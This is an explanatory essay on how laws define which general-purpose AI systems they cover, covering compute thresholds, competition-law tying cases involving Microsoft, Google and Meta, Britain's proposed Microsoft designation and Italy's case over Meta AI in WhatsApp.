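# Which AI systems does a law cover? Drawing scope lines around general-purpose AI

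## How a law decides which AI systems it covers

A scope rule is the part of a law that decides which systems, services or companies the law applies to. Scope is much harder to settle for general-purpose AI than for most products. A toy-safety law, for example, covers toys, and lawyers dispute only a few unusual cases. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can competently do many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, which people use by talking to them, are products built on such models.

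Which laws cover an AI assistant may depend on what a person uses it for. Suppose a woman who is moving house asks one assistant to search the web for flats, draft a sublet contract for her old place, and repair a small program that tracks her spending. She then tells it about the break-up that made her move. Rules for search engines might cover the search for flats, and rules about legal services might cover the contract. The program repair probably falls under only ordinary contract and liability law. The conversation about the break-up could fall under the newer statutes on companion chatbots, or it might not, because the company never sold the assistant as a companion.

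Many people mix their uses like this. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 64% used them "very often" for practical tasks and 31% used them for personal and emotional support, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 31% seems to include occasional use. The sample probably overrepresents keen users, since it came from an online panel and 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study of the British public. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports similar proportions: 49% of messages ask for information or advice, 40% are for getting a task done, and 11% are personal reflection, exploration or play.

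Users don't change products when they change subjects, which matters for a law's scope. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that people bring their distress to the same chatbot they use for writing and everyday questions, without first choosing a mental-health service. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that conversations in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion were 43% roleplay and 24% mental health, while those in which they treated it as an assistant tended to involve emails, translation and job hunting.

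### What a rule can attach to

"The assistant" is really several things stacked on top of one another, and a rule can attach to any of them.

The model is the lowest layer a law can cover. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use "model" to mean the weights (the numbers produced by training) and the source code, and "system" to mean everything beyond that, though they warn that the distinction is not settled. In practice, the AI system is the usable product, which combines the model with an interface, instructions and tools such as web search, and can do more than the model alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, stress that capabilities now come partly from this surrounding software and from the computing power that runs the system, which is one reason they dislike rules that apply only to models.

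A law can target an AI model, a feature built on it in another product (as Google has done in Gmail, Docs and Search), a particular person's use of it, or the company that trains the model, runs the product, or both. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the chain from chip designers to end users more finely, into seven stages. OpenAI appears at two of them because it both trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, and complain that the press calls all of them "AI legislation" whether the subject is deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue systems.

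The choice of layer has large consequences. A rule on the model follows it into every product that contains it, including the harmless ones. A rule on a feature can leave a standalone app with the same abilities untouched. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms, has this second problem. It reaches AI functions inside the services on its list, while a standalone assistant may escape however large it grows, according to ICLE's *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. (The paper mostly urges caution about extending the Act, so it is not pointing out the gap in order to have it closed.)

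### Scope, duties and two ways to miss

A scope rule determines whether a law applies. The duties are what a covered company must then do, such as notify a regulator, test for dangers or give rivals access. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides scope into what the law regulates, whom it regulates, where it applies and from when. The hard questions about general-purpose AI are mostly about what the law regulates, though some are about whom.

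It helps to consider scope and duties separately, because a crude scope rule can be tolerable if the duties it triggers are light. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a trigger on these terms. They want it to be a first filter that flags models for testing. The test results would then determine what precautions the developer must take. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests. The mistake would be far more serious if the filter triggered a ban.

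A scope rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that, given its purpose, need no regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Both judgements depend on knowing that purpose, which legislatures don't always make clear.

The first American law on driverless cars, passed in Nevada in 2011, was over-inclusive. It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a human's active intervention, and defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine mimic human behaviour. Commentators soon noticed that this covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, pairs this example with an under-inclusive law. In 1992 Congress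 put royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music. It expected digital tape to become the main format for home listening, and its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer's hard drive. A federal appeals court therefore held that the law did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a hard drive. Within six years of its passage, the law had almost no practical effect.

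Some error of this sort is worth accepting. The same article uses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's example of a speed limit. Some people drive safely above 55 miles per hour and some dangerously below it, but drivers and police can apply "55" far more easily than "drive safely".

### Seven places to draw the line

In competition law, a relevant market is the set of products that buyers treat as close enough substitutes to limit one another's prices or quality. Authorities often define its boundaries with the hypothetical monopolist test, judging whether a single seller of the whole group could profitably make its terms slightly worse. In tying cases, where a firm supplies one product only together with another, they also consider whether enough buyers would want the two separately. Both methods rely on evidence of what buyers do, so the boundaries can move as products change. But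 the process is slow, and each finding is specific to its dispute.

Legislatures more often write a list of categories, such as online search engines, and the regulator decides whether a product fits one. Some regimes add a designation, a formal decision that a named company or service falls under the stricter rules. The main advantage of a category is that its duties are already worked out for that kind of service. But an assistant that works as a search engine only some of the time fits such a list badly. In ICLE's reading of the Digital Markets Act, standalone assistants don't clearly match any entry unless regulators stretch "search engine", "browser" or "virtual assistant" to include them.

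Many safety laws define their scope by intended purpose, the use a provider declares for its product. This is sensible for a thermometer, but the maker of a general assistant can declare no particular purpose, or can state in its terms that the product gives no medical advice while people keep asking it about their medicines. A regulator can instead look at actual use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends something close to this, with rules aimed at use cases and their impact and technical proxies used sparingly. An Illinois law on discriminatory AI in hiring, for example, applies when someone uses AI to hire, whatever the software. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such rules can burden developers as much as rules on models do, because customers who face compliance costs buy less.

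A law can also cover AI models because they are general-purpose. The EU AI Act has a legal category for general-purpose AI models, based on the range of tasks a model can competently perform. This is the only basis on the list for which having many purposes isn't a problem, because those many purposes are the reason the law applies. Deciding how wide the range must be is difficult. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call a precise list of capabilities and tasks unfeasible and instead rely largely on training compute, which a developer can count.

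A law can decide which AI systems it covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A compute threshold is an amount above which a rule applies, or above which the law presumes that it applies. Heim and Koessler make the best case for using compute. It tracks capability reasonably well, a developer can estimate it before training starts, it costs little to calculate, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. They also acknowledge that it is only a rough stand-in for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more critical and offer a good counterexample, OpenAI's o1-mini. This small 2024 model beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024.

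A law could instead define its scope by what a model can do, either measured directly or inferred from a proxy such as compute. Direct measurement is more closely tied to risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more distant one. But capability tests are harder to run, and they require a finished or partly finished model, so the results come late. Schuett raises a different doubt, that a capability alone is too little for a regulator to go on, since an industrial robot and a vending machine can both move physical objects. He suggests combining elements, such as a capability and an application. This seems right for narrow systems, but it helps less with an assistant, whose applications nobody can list.

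Finally, a law can define its scope by company rather than by product. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger such as a firm's yearly spending on AI research or compute. They expect it to cover the five to ten American firms at the frontier, whatever those firms build next, along with risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as an insider sabotaging a lab's safety systems. It would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

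### Counting training compute

Computers train a model by passing text through it in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and adjusting the model's parameters (also called weights) to improve its predictions. The arithmetic this takes is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so running it at that speed for a week comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

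For a dense language model, one in which every parameter does work on every token, there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token in training. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, adding four. A model with 1 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 9 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about what 480 A100s can do in a week at peak speed, and just below the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission uses as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

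Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, so a regulator can't tell from the total alone how much each contributed. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about eleven times as many.

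The formula overestimates the computation for "mixture of experts" models, because they use only some of their parameters on each token. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they actually reached. One of the Commission's examples, a language model of about a billion parameters, took 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the figure in the worked example for a model of the same size. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the worked example's estimate of 9 × 10^22 could mean a true figure as high as 1.2 × 10^23, so the model might be on either side of the line. Heim and Koessler would also leave out the fine-tuning that follows the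 main training run, which the Commission includes.

### Substitutes and dangers

It is unclear whether competition law's tools for defining markets and judging product tying can set the scope of AI laws more generally, or whether general-purpose models need a boundary based on capability. Competition law considers whether buyers would switch between products, while safety law considers what harm a system could do, so the two can classify the same products quite differently.

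A website selling contract templates competes with an AI assistant that can draft a sublet contract. If enough customers switched between them, the two might belong in one relevant market, but an AI safety law has no reason to cover the template site. A model sold only to biology laboratories and an assistant sold to the public might share a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, without sharing any customers. A market boundary would separate them despite the shared danger.

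Safety regulators can still borrow one part of the European competition test for tying. According to ICLE, an authority must show that the two products are distinct, that the firm is dominant in the market for the first, that users have no real choice to get the first without the second, and that the conduct can shut out rivals. The first requirement is close to what safety regulators must decide whenever a company builds an assistant into a messaging app or a word processor, namely whether the result is a new system or part of the old one. Competition authorities have decades of practice at deciding whether products are distinct. The other three requirements concern market power and how a firm uses it, but a system can harm people even if the firm behind it has no market power.

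## Microsoft's bundles: when are two products one?

Judges were deciding whether two things are separate products long before anyone sold software, but many of the hardest cases since the 1990s have involved Microsoft. The company built a web browser into Windows, and then a media player. It later added Teams, its chat and meeting service, to its Office suites, and it is now adding its Copilot assistant to much of what it sells to businesses. Each time, rivals complained that Microsoft was using a product people needed to push one they might not have chosen.

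Tying worries competition authorities because a seller with power over one product can win customers for another without making it better or cheaper. But most bundles are harmless. Shops sell shoes in pairs with the laces already in them, and it would be absurd for a law to treat the left shoe as forced on buyers of the right one. Courts therefore need a way to tell whether a bundle is two products tied together or a single product.

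### The hospital and its anaesthetists

In American law a tie is automatically illegal if a plaintiff proves four things:

- The seller has bundled two separate products.
- It has market power in one of them (the tying product).
- It leaves customers no choice but to take the other (the tied product) as well.
- The arrangement affects a substantial amount of trade in the tied product.

Lawyers call this the per se rule. A court applying it doesn't weigh the bundle's benefits against its harms. A plaintiff who can't meet the rule's requirements may still win under the "rule of reason" by showing that the bundle does competition more harm than good, but that is much harder.

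The modern way of deciding whether something is one product or two comes from *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist, had applied to join the staff of East Jefferson Hospital in 1977. The hospital's board turned him down because Roux & Associates had a contract to provide all the anaesthesia there. Hyde sued, arguing that patients who wanted to use the hospital's operating theatres had to take Roux's anaesthetists too, and that this was a tie.

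The hospital replied that it sold a single package, an operation with everything the operation needs. Nobody buys an anaesthetic for its own sake, but the Court had already condemned ties between things that were useless apart, such as IBM's tabulating machines and the punch cards that went into them. The Court held that whether two things are one product depends on the demand for them, not on how closely they work together. They are two products if enough buyers want to choose the second separately to make selling it separately efficient.

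Under that test, called the separate-demand test, surgery and anaesthesia were two products because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist, especially for childbirth, and anaesthesia appeared separately on the bill. The test is convenient because a judge can apply it by looking at what people buy and how sellers charge for it, without understanding how the product works.

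Hyde lost anyway, because the hospital didn't have enough market power. About 70% of patients living in Jefferson Parish went to other hospitals, and the New Orleans area had at least twenty hospitals. People who disliked Roux's anaesthetists could have their operation elsewhere. Hyde also hadn't shown that the contract harmed competition among anaesthetists more broadly.

All nine justices agreed that he should lose, but they disagreed about whether there were one or two products. The majority counted two because patients wanted to choose their anaesthetist. Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, thought there was only one. In her view a tied product has to be something that some people would want without the tying product, and no one wants an anaesthetic without an operation. Microsoft's lawyers would later make an argument much like hers, with the roles of the two products reversed.

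### The browser

Microsoft's first fight over the browser depended on a different definition, that of an "integrated product". In a settlement with the Justice Department, approved by a court in 1995, Microsoft had promised not to make PC makers license other products as a condition of getting Windows, but it kept the right to develop "integrated products". When it required PC makers to take Internet Explorer with Windows 95, the Department argued that this broke the promise. In 1998 the DC Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Microsoft. It read "integrated product" to mean a combination that offers advantages buyers couldn't get by buying the parts and combining them themselves, and it required only a plausible claim of such an advantage. The majority did not want judges second-guessing software design.

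This test is far more generous than the one in *Jefferson Parish*, since almost any engineer can think of some advantage in building two things together. But the court was interpreting a settlement and did not change the general law of tying.

The Justice Department and a group of states had by then brought a much bigger case, *United States v. Microsoft*. They alleged that Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows by selling the two together at one price and refusing to let PC makers remove the browser. Microsoft also left the browser out of Windows 98's tool for uninstalling programs, and in some situations Windows opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen another browser. The trial judge applied the separate-demand test, found that Windows and Internet Explorer were two products, and held the tie automatically illegal.

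In 2001 the DC Circuit threw that ruling out because it objected to how the separate-demand test works when a company combines two things for the first time. The court didn't deny that many people wanted to choose their own browser.

Bundles save money and trouble. If they didn't, the judges observed, people would buy a computer's keyboard, monitor and disk drive in separate transactions, probably from different makers. The separate-demand test is meant to help courts detect such benefits without having to measure them. If hardly anyone wants the items separately, the bundle is probably efficient, and courts can leave it alone. Courts can assess demand directly, by looking at what customers ask for, or indirectly, by looking at whether other firms in competitive markets also sell the items together.

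Both kinds of evidence reflect a market without the new combination, because customers formed their habits when the items were separate and other firms haven't integrated them yet. The court called the test "backward-looking" for this reason. The judges mentioned spell checkers as an example of useful bundling. In the early 1980s people bought them as separate programs to run alongside a word processor. A court looking at the first word processor with a built-in spell checker would have found plenty of separate demand and no custom of bundling, so it would have counted two products, though ten years later it would have counted one. The test therefore puts the first company to integrate at the most risk, even though its integration may be useful.

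The other elements of the per se rule wouldn't reliably protect a beneficial integration either, because a seller with market power can also improve its products. So the court sent the claim back for a trial under the rule of reason. It limited its ruling to cases in which the tying product is software whose main purpose is to be a platform for other companies' applications and the tied product is complementary software.

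The argument is strong, but it supports only caution about automatic illegality. The court did not find that Windows and Internet Explorer were one product, or that bundling them was lawful. The tying claim was never retried because the Justice Department dropped it in September 2001.

Microsoft still lost the part of the case about how it had protected its monopoly in operating systems. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the judgment, one of the illegal acts was building the browser into Windows "in a non-removable way while excluding rivals". Microsoft had offered no adequate reason for making the browser impossible to uninstall. The settlement that followed required Microsoft to let users and PC makers hide its browser and similar programs, but the underlying code stayed in Windows, so in practice the remedy treated that code as part of the operating system.

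### The media player

European authorities ruled the other way on a very similar bundle. In 2004 the European Commission found that, since May 1999, Microsoft had offered Windows only to customers who also took Windows Media Player. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for this and for refusing to give makers of server software the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. In 2007 the EU's General Court (then called the Court of First Instance) upheld the Commission on both findings.

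The European test for tying, which ICLE summarised, also begins with whether the products are distinct. The Commission had plenty of evidence that media players and operating systems were distinct products. RealNetworks and others made media players but not operating systems. Microsoft offered versions of its player for other companies' operating systems, and people downloaded players separately. Some businesses wanted PCs without a player so that their staff wouldn't watch videos at work.

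Microsoft in effect reversed O'Connor's argument. It said the proper question was whether anyone wanted Windows without a media player, and practically nobody did. The General Court thought this would mean that complementary goods could never be separate products. It drew on an earlier case about Hilti, which makes nail guns. Nobody wants a nail-gun magazine without nails, yet the European courts had held that the magazines and the nails were separate products, since other companies made nails that fitted.

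Three other parts of the judgment matter for anything a company now adds to its software. First, the court accepted that two products can become one over time in a fast-moving industry, but it judged the question as of May 1999, when the bundling began, so Microsoft couldn't rely on what customers had come to expect since. Second, it made no difference that the player was free and that people could ignore it, because they still couldn't get Windows without it. Third, the court held that a bundle can be illegal even if it follows the custom of the trade, whereas American judges treat custom as evidence that there is only one product.

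The Commission had to show that the tie could shut out competitors, rather than treating the bundle as automatically illegal. It did so by tracing the effects of having one player on nearly every new PC. Companies that made music and video had a reason to use Microsoft's format, because they knew their customers could play it, and software developers had a similar reason to write for Microsoft's player. Rivals could make a player just as good but could not get it onto as many PCs. The two courts were therefore closer on method than their results suggest. The American judges wanted evidence of harm and sent the claim back for a trial that never took place, while the Commission had already gathered its evidence.

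The remedy failed. The Commission ordered Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without the player, and in 2005 Microsoft released Windows XP N at the same price as the full version. The large PC makers ignored it. By Microsoft's account, it had sold fewer than 2,000 copies by the spring of 2006, compared with about 35 million copies of ordinary Windows XP in Europe.

The sales figures are weak evidence for Microsoft's claim that there was only ever one product, because few people will pay full price for a version with something missing. The Commission had identified demand for a choice of players, and buyers could get that choice by taking ordinary Windows and downloading RealPlayer. The episode does show that an authority can correctly find two products and still have no useful way to separate them.

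The European Commission took a different approach in its later case, in which it alleged that Microsoft was illegally tying Internet Explorer to Windows. In 2009 it let the bundle remain but accepted Microsoft's offer to show European users a screen from which they could pick a browser. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million because the company had failed to show the screen on some 15 million PCs for more than a year.

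### Apps on a phone, and Teams

The Commission applied the same reasoning to apps in its case against Google's Android phone operating system. Google licensed its Play Store to phone makers only if they also installed its Search app and its Chrome browser. Google relied heavily on the fact that phone owners could download a rival in seconds, but the Commission answered that people tend to stay with the apps they find on the phone. It fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018. In 2022 the General Court accepted the tying findings but annulled another part of the decision, about payments to phone makers, and cut the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed to the EU's highest court. In June 2025 the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, recommended that they dismiss the appeal.

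Microsoft was more cooperative over Teams. It added Teams to its Office suites for businesses in 2017, and Slack, a rival chat service, complained to the Commission in 2020. The Commission's preliminary view was that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office applications. In September 2025 the Commission closed the case by making Microsoft's promises binding. Microsoft has to offer versions of the suites without Teams at a lower price, and it widened the price difference on some suites by half after competitors said its first offer was too small. It also has to let rival services work with its other software and let customers take their data out of Teams. Most of the promises last seven years, but those on working with rivals and exporting data last ten.

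These terms correct the obvious mistake with Windows XP N, because a customer who gives up Teams now saves money. The promise to work with rivals may matter more. The Commission reported in its decision that customers value how well Teams fits with Microsoft's other products, and that few would move to a competitor that didn't fit equally well. If that is right, selling Teams separately does little for Slack unless Slack can integrate just as well. The decision doesn't settle how to count products, because the Commission accepted Microsoft's promises without finding that the company broke the law, and Microsoft disputed the Commission's preliminary conclusions.

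### Britain's proposal: five products, one activity

On 16 October 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, a designation that lets the regulator write rules for a particular company. The final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The CMA can make the designation without proving a tie. A plaintiff in a tying case has to show that the products are separate, whereas the CMA wants to treat several products as one.

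The grouping goes back to the CMA's *Notice under section 11(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which opened the investigation in May. It lists five activities, which EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) confirms are also the five in the October proposal:

- the suite of office applications, such as Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams
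- the Windows operating system for PCs
- the Windows operating system for servers
- SQL Server, a database program
- security software, which controls who can sign in and watches for attacks

British law lets the CMA treat several activities as a single one if a company can combine them to fulfil a specific purpose. The purpose in the CMA's notice is to provide a software environment in which organisations can do their work "effectively, securely and at scale". That isn't very specific, since plenty of other things an office buys would fit it.

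The evidence behind the grouping is more persuasive than the definition. Microsoft gives discounts to businesses that buy across the range. Its products work together easily, so replacing one with a rival's can mean retraining staff and rebuilding security procedures. The CMA estimates that 20 to 30 million people in British organisations use Microsoft's office suite, and it regards Google Workspace, the nearest alternative, as only a partial overlap. These facts suggest that customers don't choose the five products entirely independently, but they don't show that Microsoft is equally strong in all five. In servers, for example, Windows Server accounts for only 30% to 40% of use on Microsoft's own cloud in Britain, according to the notice.

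Copilot is harder to place than the rest. The CMA defined the activities by function, so any current or future Microsoft product that performs one of those functions is likely to be in scope. It therefore treated the Copilot features in Word, Excel, Outlook and OneNote as part of the office suite, along with the assistant in the separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It left open whether Copilot also belongs in the other four activities, because Microsoft has AI products at every layer of its technology. The investigation does not focus on consumer use, so an accountant's use of Copilot to check a spreadsheet at work is clearly covered, but her use of it at home to check her household budget probably isn't.

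None of the five activities in the October proposal is an AI assistant as such, and AI appears mainly in the plans for later work. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* that the CMA will investigate whether customers can freely choose the AI tools they want and whether rivals can compete with Copilot on equal terms. According to EconoTimes, the CMA's accompanying roadmap also lists AI features in office software as a subject for possible further work. The CMA therefore treats Copilot as a feature of office suites when it draws the boundary, but as a product with competitors when it considers remedies.

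Under the British statute, the CMA can stop a designated company from requiring or encouraging users to take its other products alongside the designated ones. It can therefore act on a bundle without first deciding whether the bundled item is part of the designated activity. A court hearing a tying claim, however, must first decide whether the bundle is one product or two.

### Microsoft argues for more products

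In its June reply to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) objected to treating the five products as one "ecosystem", though it was prepared to have them investigated separately. It argued that they serve different purposes, go to different customers and face different competitors, and that many organisations mix suppliers. On servers, it pointed out that Linux runs more than two-thirds of customers' computing cores on Microsoft's own cloud.

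In the Windows cases, Microsoft argued for fewer products than the authorities saw, and here it argues for more. A company can reasonably hold both positions, since a browser may be closer to an operating system than a database is. But the reversal shows how much the preferred count depends on the legal consequences, because a defendant in a tying case wants one product, while a company facing designation wants as many as possible, each with its own competitors.

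Microsoft's account of Copilot contains arguments for both one product and two. It describes Copilot as an optional paid add-on that a customer's administrators control, which sounds like a separate product. It also states that every major technology company now builds AI into the software it already sells, and that all modern software comes with AI functions, which a lawyer defending a tie would use to argue that there is only one product. An Anonymous provider of AI services (2026) complicated the first claim by pointing to a list of Microsoft licences that include Copilot Chat, a version of the assistant, at no extra charge. If a customer can't get the licence without the chat, that version is more like Windows Media Player than a paid add-on.

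Other replies differed on how wide the scope should be. The anonymous provider wanted the CMA to include AI features embedded in other products and to assess Microsoft's software as one integrated whole. It also pointed to Microsoft's strength in programmers' tools, citing a survey in which 88.1% of respondents used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing (2026) welcomed the investigation and called Microsoft's market power in business software "unparalleled". Academics writing as Shaping Competition in the Digital Age supported the investigation but warned that grouping the five activities could hide how competition differs between them. ITIF, an American think tank, objected in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that the scope was too broad and followed the company instead of the product.

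The CMA published the replies to the October proposal on 2 December, and they showed the same division. EconoTimes reported that Microsoft again called the scope too broad and argued that success does not prove entrenched power. Google, which has obvious commercial reasons for its view, supported designation, as did the Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google. Google cited the Teams commitments and the 2004 order on server software as precedents for acting quickly, but left out the order on the media player, a less encouraging precedent.

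The academics' worry seems the most serious of these. If Microsoft's position is strong in office software and weak in databases, a single designation could let the CMA write rules for databases based on evidence about Word. The CMA has kept the option of treating the activities separately, which would limit this risk.

### Counting the products in a chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that summarises documents, searches the web and helps with programming, and a rival accuses it of tying those three tools to the chatbot. Assume the company has market power in chatbots, which a real plaintiff would have to prove. How many products is the company selling?

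The coding aid is most clearly a separate product under *Jefferson Parish*. Programmers buy coding assistants separately, and Microsoft names Cursor, which sells one, among the substantial and growing businesses that compete with it. Web search is similar, as people used search engines for decades before chatbots existed. Companies have sold stand-alone summarising tools, but a person who has a chatbot has little reason to get one, and the major assistants all summarise, so a court would probably treat the summariser as part of the chatbot. That makes three products: the chatbot with its summariser, the search tool and the coding aid.

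Under the DC Circuit's 1998 reading of "integrated product", the chatbot would probably count as one product. It can search for a software library's documentation, summarise it and write code that uses it, all in one conversation, which is a plausible advantage over three tools that don't share what the user has told them. But the advantage shrinks if users can easily connect tools they choose themselves. Microsoft told the CMA that it supports an open standard, the Model Context Protocol, through which any AI agent can connect to outside tools and data. The claim that only the seller can combine the tools becomes weaker as such standards improve.

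In 2001 the same court would have accepted that there were three products but would not have decided the case on that basis. The rival would also have to show that bundling harmed competition in search tools or coding aids by more than it benefited users. The ruling applied this more lenient test to platforms, meaning software whose main purpose is to run other companies' applications. A chatbot with a large store of third-party apps might qualify, while a simple one might face the stricter per se rule.

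European judges would look for independent suppliers of each tool and determine when the bundling began. Search and coding would almost certainly count as separate products, and it wouldn't help the company much that all its competitors bundle them too. Whether the summariser counts depends largely on the date. If the company added it while other firms were doing good business selling summarising tools, it would be a fourth product. If the chatbot could summarise from launch, the company never joined two things together.

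| Tool | US separate-demand test (1984) | "Integrated product" (1998) | EU media player judgment (2007) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Part of the chatbot | Part of the chatbot | Depends on when the company added it |
| Search tool | Separate | Part of the chatbot, unless users can connect their own equally well | Separate |
| Coding aid | Separate | Part of the chatbot, with the same exception | Separate |
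| Products in all | Three | Probably one | Three or four |

The table makes the tools look more alike than they are. A search tool is separate software that the model calls on, and the company could remove it or replace it with a competitor's. The model learned to summarise during training, with the same parameters it uses for everything else. The coding aid's editor and the software that runs the code are separate components, but the ability to write code is in the model. No one can order a version of the model without the ability to summarise the way the Commission ordered a version of Windows without the media player. The company could train the model to refuse, or hide the button, as the American settlement allowed PC makers to hide the browser, but the model would still have the ability.

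The separate-demand test still works reasonably well for the upper layers of an AI assistant, such as tools, apps and interfaces, because companies sell those separately and customers can compare them. It is much less useful for an ability of the model.

### What a court needs before it can find a tie

A tying claim needs two products that a court can identify. The woman who told her assistant about a break-up was using the same model and text box that had found her flats and drafted her contract, and nobody had added a companionship feature. A rival that sells companion apps could correctly say that there is separate demand for companionship, but it would struggle to point to anything the assistant's maker had bundled. Legislators who want rules for such conversations need some other way to describe them. The same is true of dangerous abilities. If a new version of a model is better at finding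 security holes in software, a court may find no second product, because training has changed what one product can do.

The claim also requires the seller to have market power, though a seller without it can do just as much harm. If East Jefferson had been the only hospital for a hundred miles, Hyde might have won with the same contract and anaesthetists. A law on patient safety would have to cover the anaesthetists whether or not the hospital had market power.

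## Meta AI inside WhatsApp

In March 2025 Meta began adding its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries. An icon for it appeared on the main screen, the search bar displayed "Ask Meta AI", and people could ask it questions in group chats. Users hadn't asked for the assistant and couldn't remove the icon. A tying claim requires separate products and market power. Both were easy to find here, because WhatsApp had run for years without an assistant and about 90% of Italians used it every month.

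That October, Meta changed its contract terms to keep rival assistants, such as ChatGPT, off WhatsApp. Lawyers call this a refusal of access, in which a dominant company denies competitors something they need, or have been using, to reach customers. Tying and refusal of access require different proof, and only refusal of access has led to orders against Meta.

### Adding the assistant

The Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened its case on 22 July 2025 on the tying theory alone. It treated WhatsApp and Meta AI as two products because people use WhatsApp to talk to each other and Meta AI to get answers to questions. Their technology also differs, since WhatsApp is built to carry millions of encrypted chats at once, while Meta AI runs on a large language model. Meta also offered the assistant separately, on a dedicated website and, in North America, in a dedicated app. The authority cited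 the EU judgment on Windows Media Player, in which Microsoft's separate versions of its player had similarly counted against the company.

The authority mainly worried that Meta could turn tens of millions of WhatsApp users into potential Meta AI users almost immediately, without having to attract them with a better assistant. It expected many of them to stay, because Meta AI remembers what people tell it and its answers become more useful over time. It also suspected that Meta was training its models on users' conversations with Meta AI. Meta's statements on this were inconsistent, though it later told the authority that it wasn't currently training on conversations in Italy.

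WhatsApp users could still chat with ChatGPT by adding it as a contact. This helps Meta less than it might seem, because in the media player case it made no difference that people could ignore Microsoft's player and download another.

### Shutting out rivals, then charging them

Rival assistants had reached WhatsApp users through its business interface, which companies use to connect their systems to the app, for example to send order confirmations. On 15 October 2025 Meta barred AI providers from offering their technology through the interface when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", and reserved the right to decide when that was so. A restaurant could still take orders through a chatbot. The ban applied to new providers immediately, and those already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave.

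Meta had in effect written its own scope rule, based on whether AI is the main thing on offer. This test works well for a restaurant, whose chatbot is there to sell meals. A general assistant isn't there to support any other business, so it will always fail the test.

On 25 November the Italian Competition Authority extended its case to cover the new terms. Under older European case law, a dominant company usually had to share its infrastructure only if competitors couldn't do without it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed this requirement in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. It ruled that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use as well as itself, keeping a competitor off it can be illegal even when the competitor could survive elsewhere. The authority relied on this ruling, so it mattered a great deal whether Meta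 had opened WhatsApp to assistants.

There is strong evidence that Meta had opened WhatsApp to general chatbots. Meta had promoted conversations with AI chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022 and charged the companies that offered them. Factoría Elcano, the Spanish company behind the assistant Luzia, told the authority that it paid Meta about $5,000 a month at first and more than $1 million a little over a year later. In November 2024 Meta made these messages free. Meta replied that the interface existed for businesses to talk to their customers, that it had never planned to include general chatbots, and that they were straining its systems. OpenAI answered that it had only a few million weekly users on WhatsApp, out of more than 2 billion, and that it had offered to help pay.

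On 22 December the authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. This was an interim measure, a temporary order an authority can make during a case if the law seems to have been broken and waiting could seriously and irreparably harm competition.

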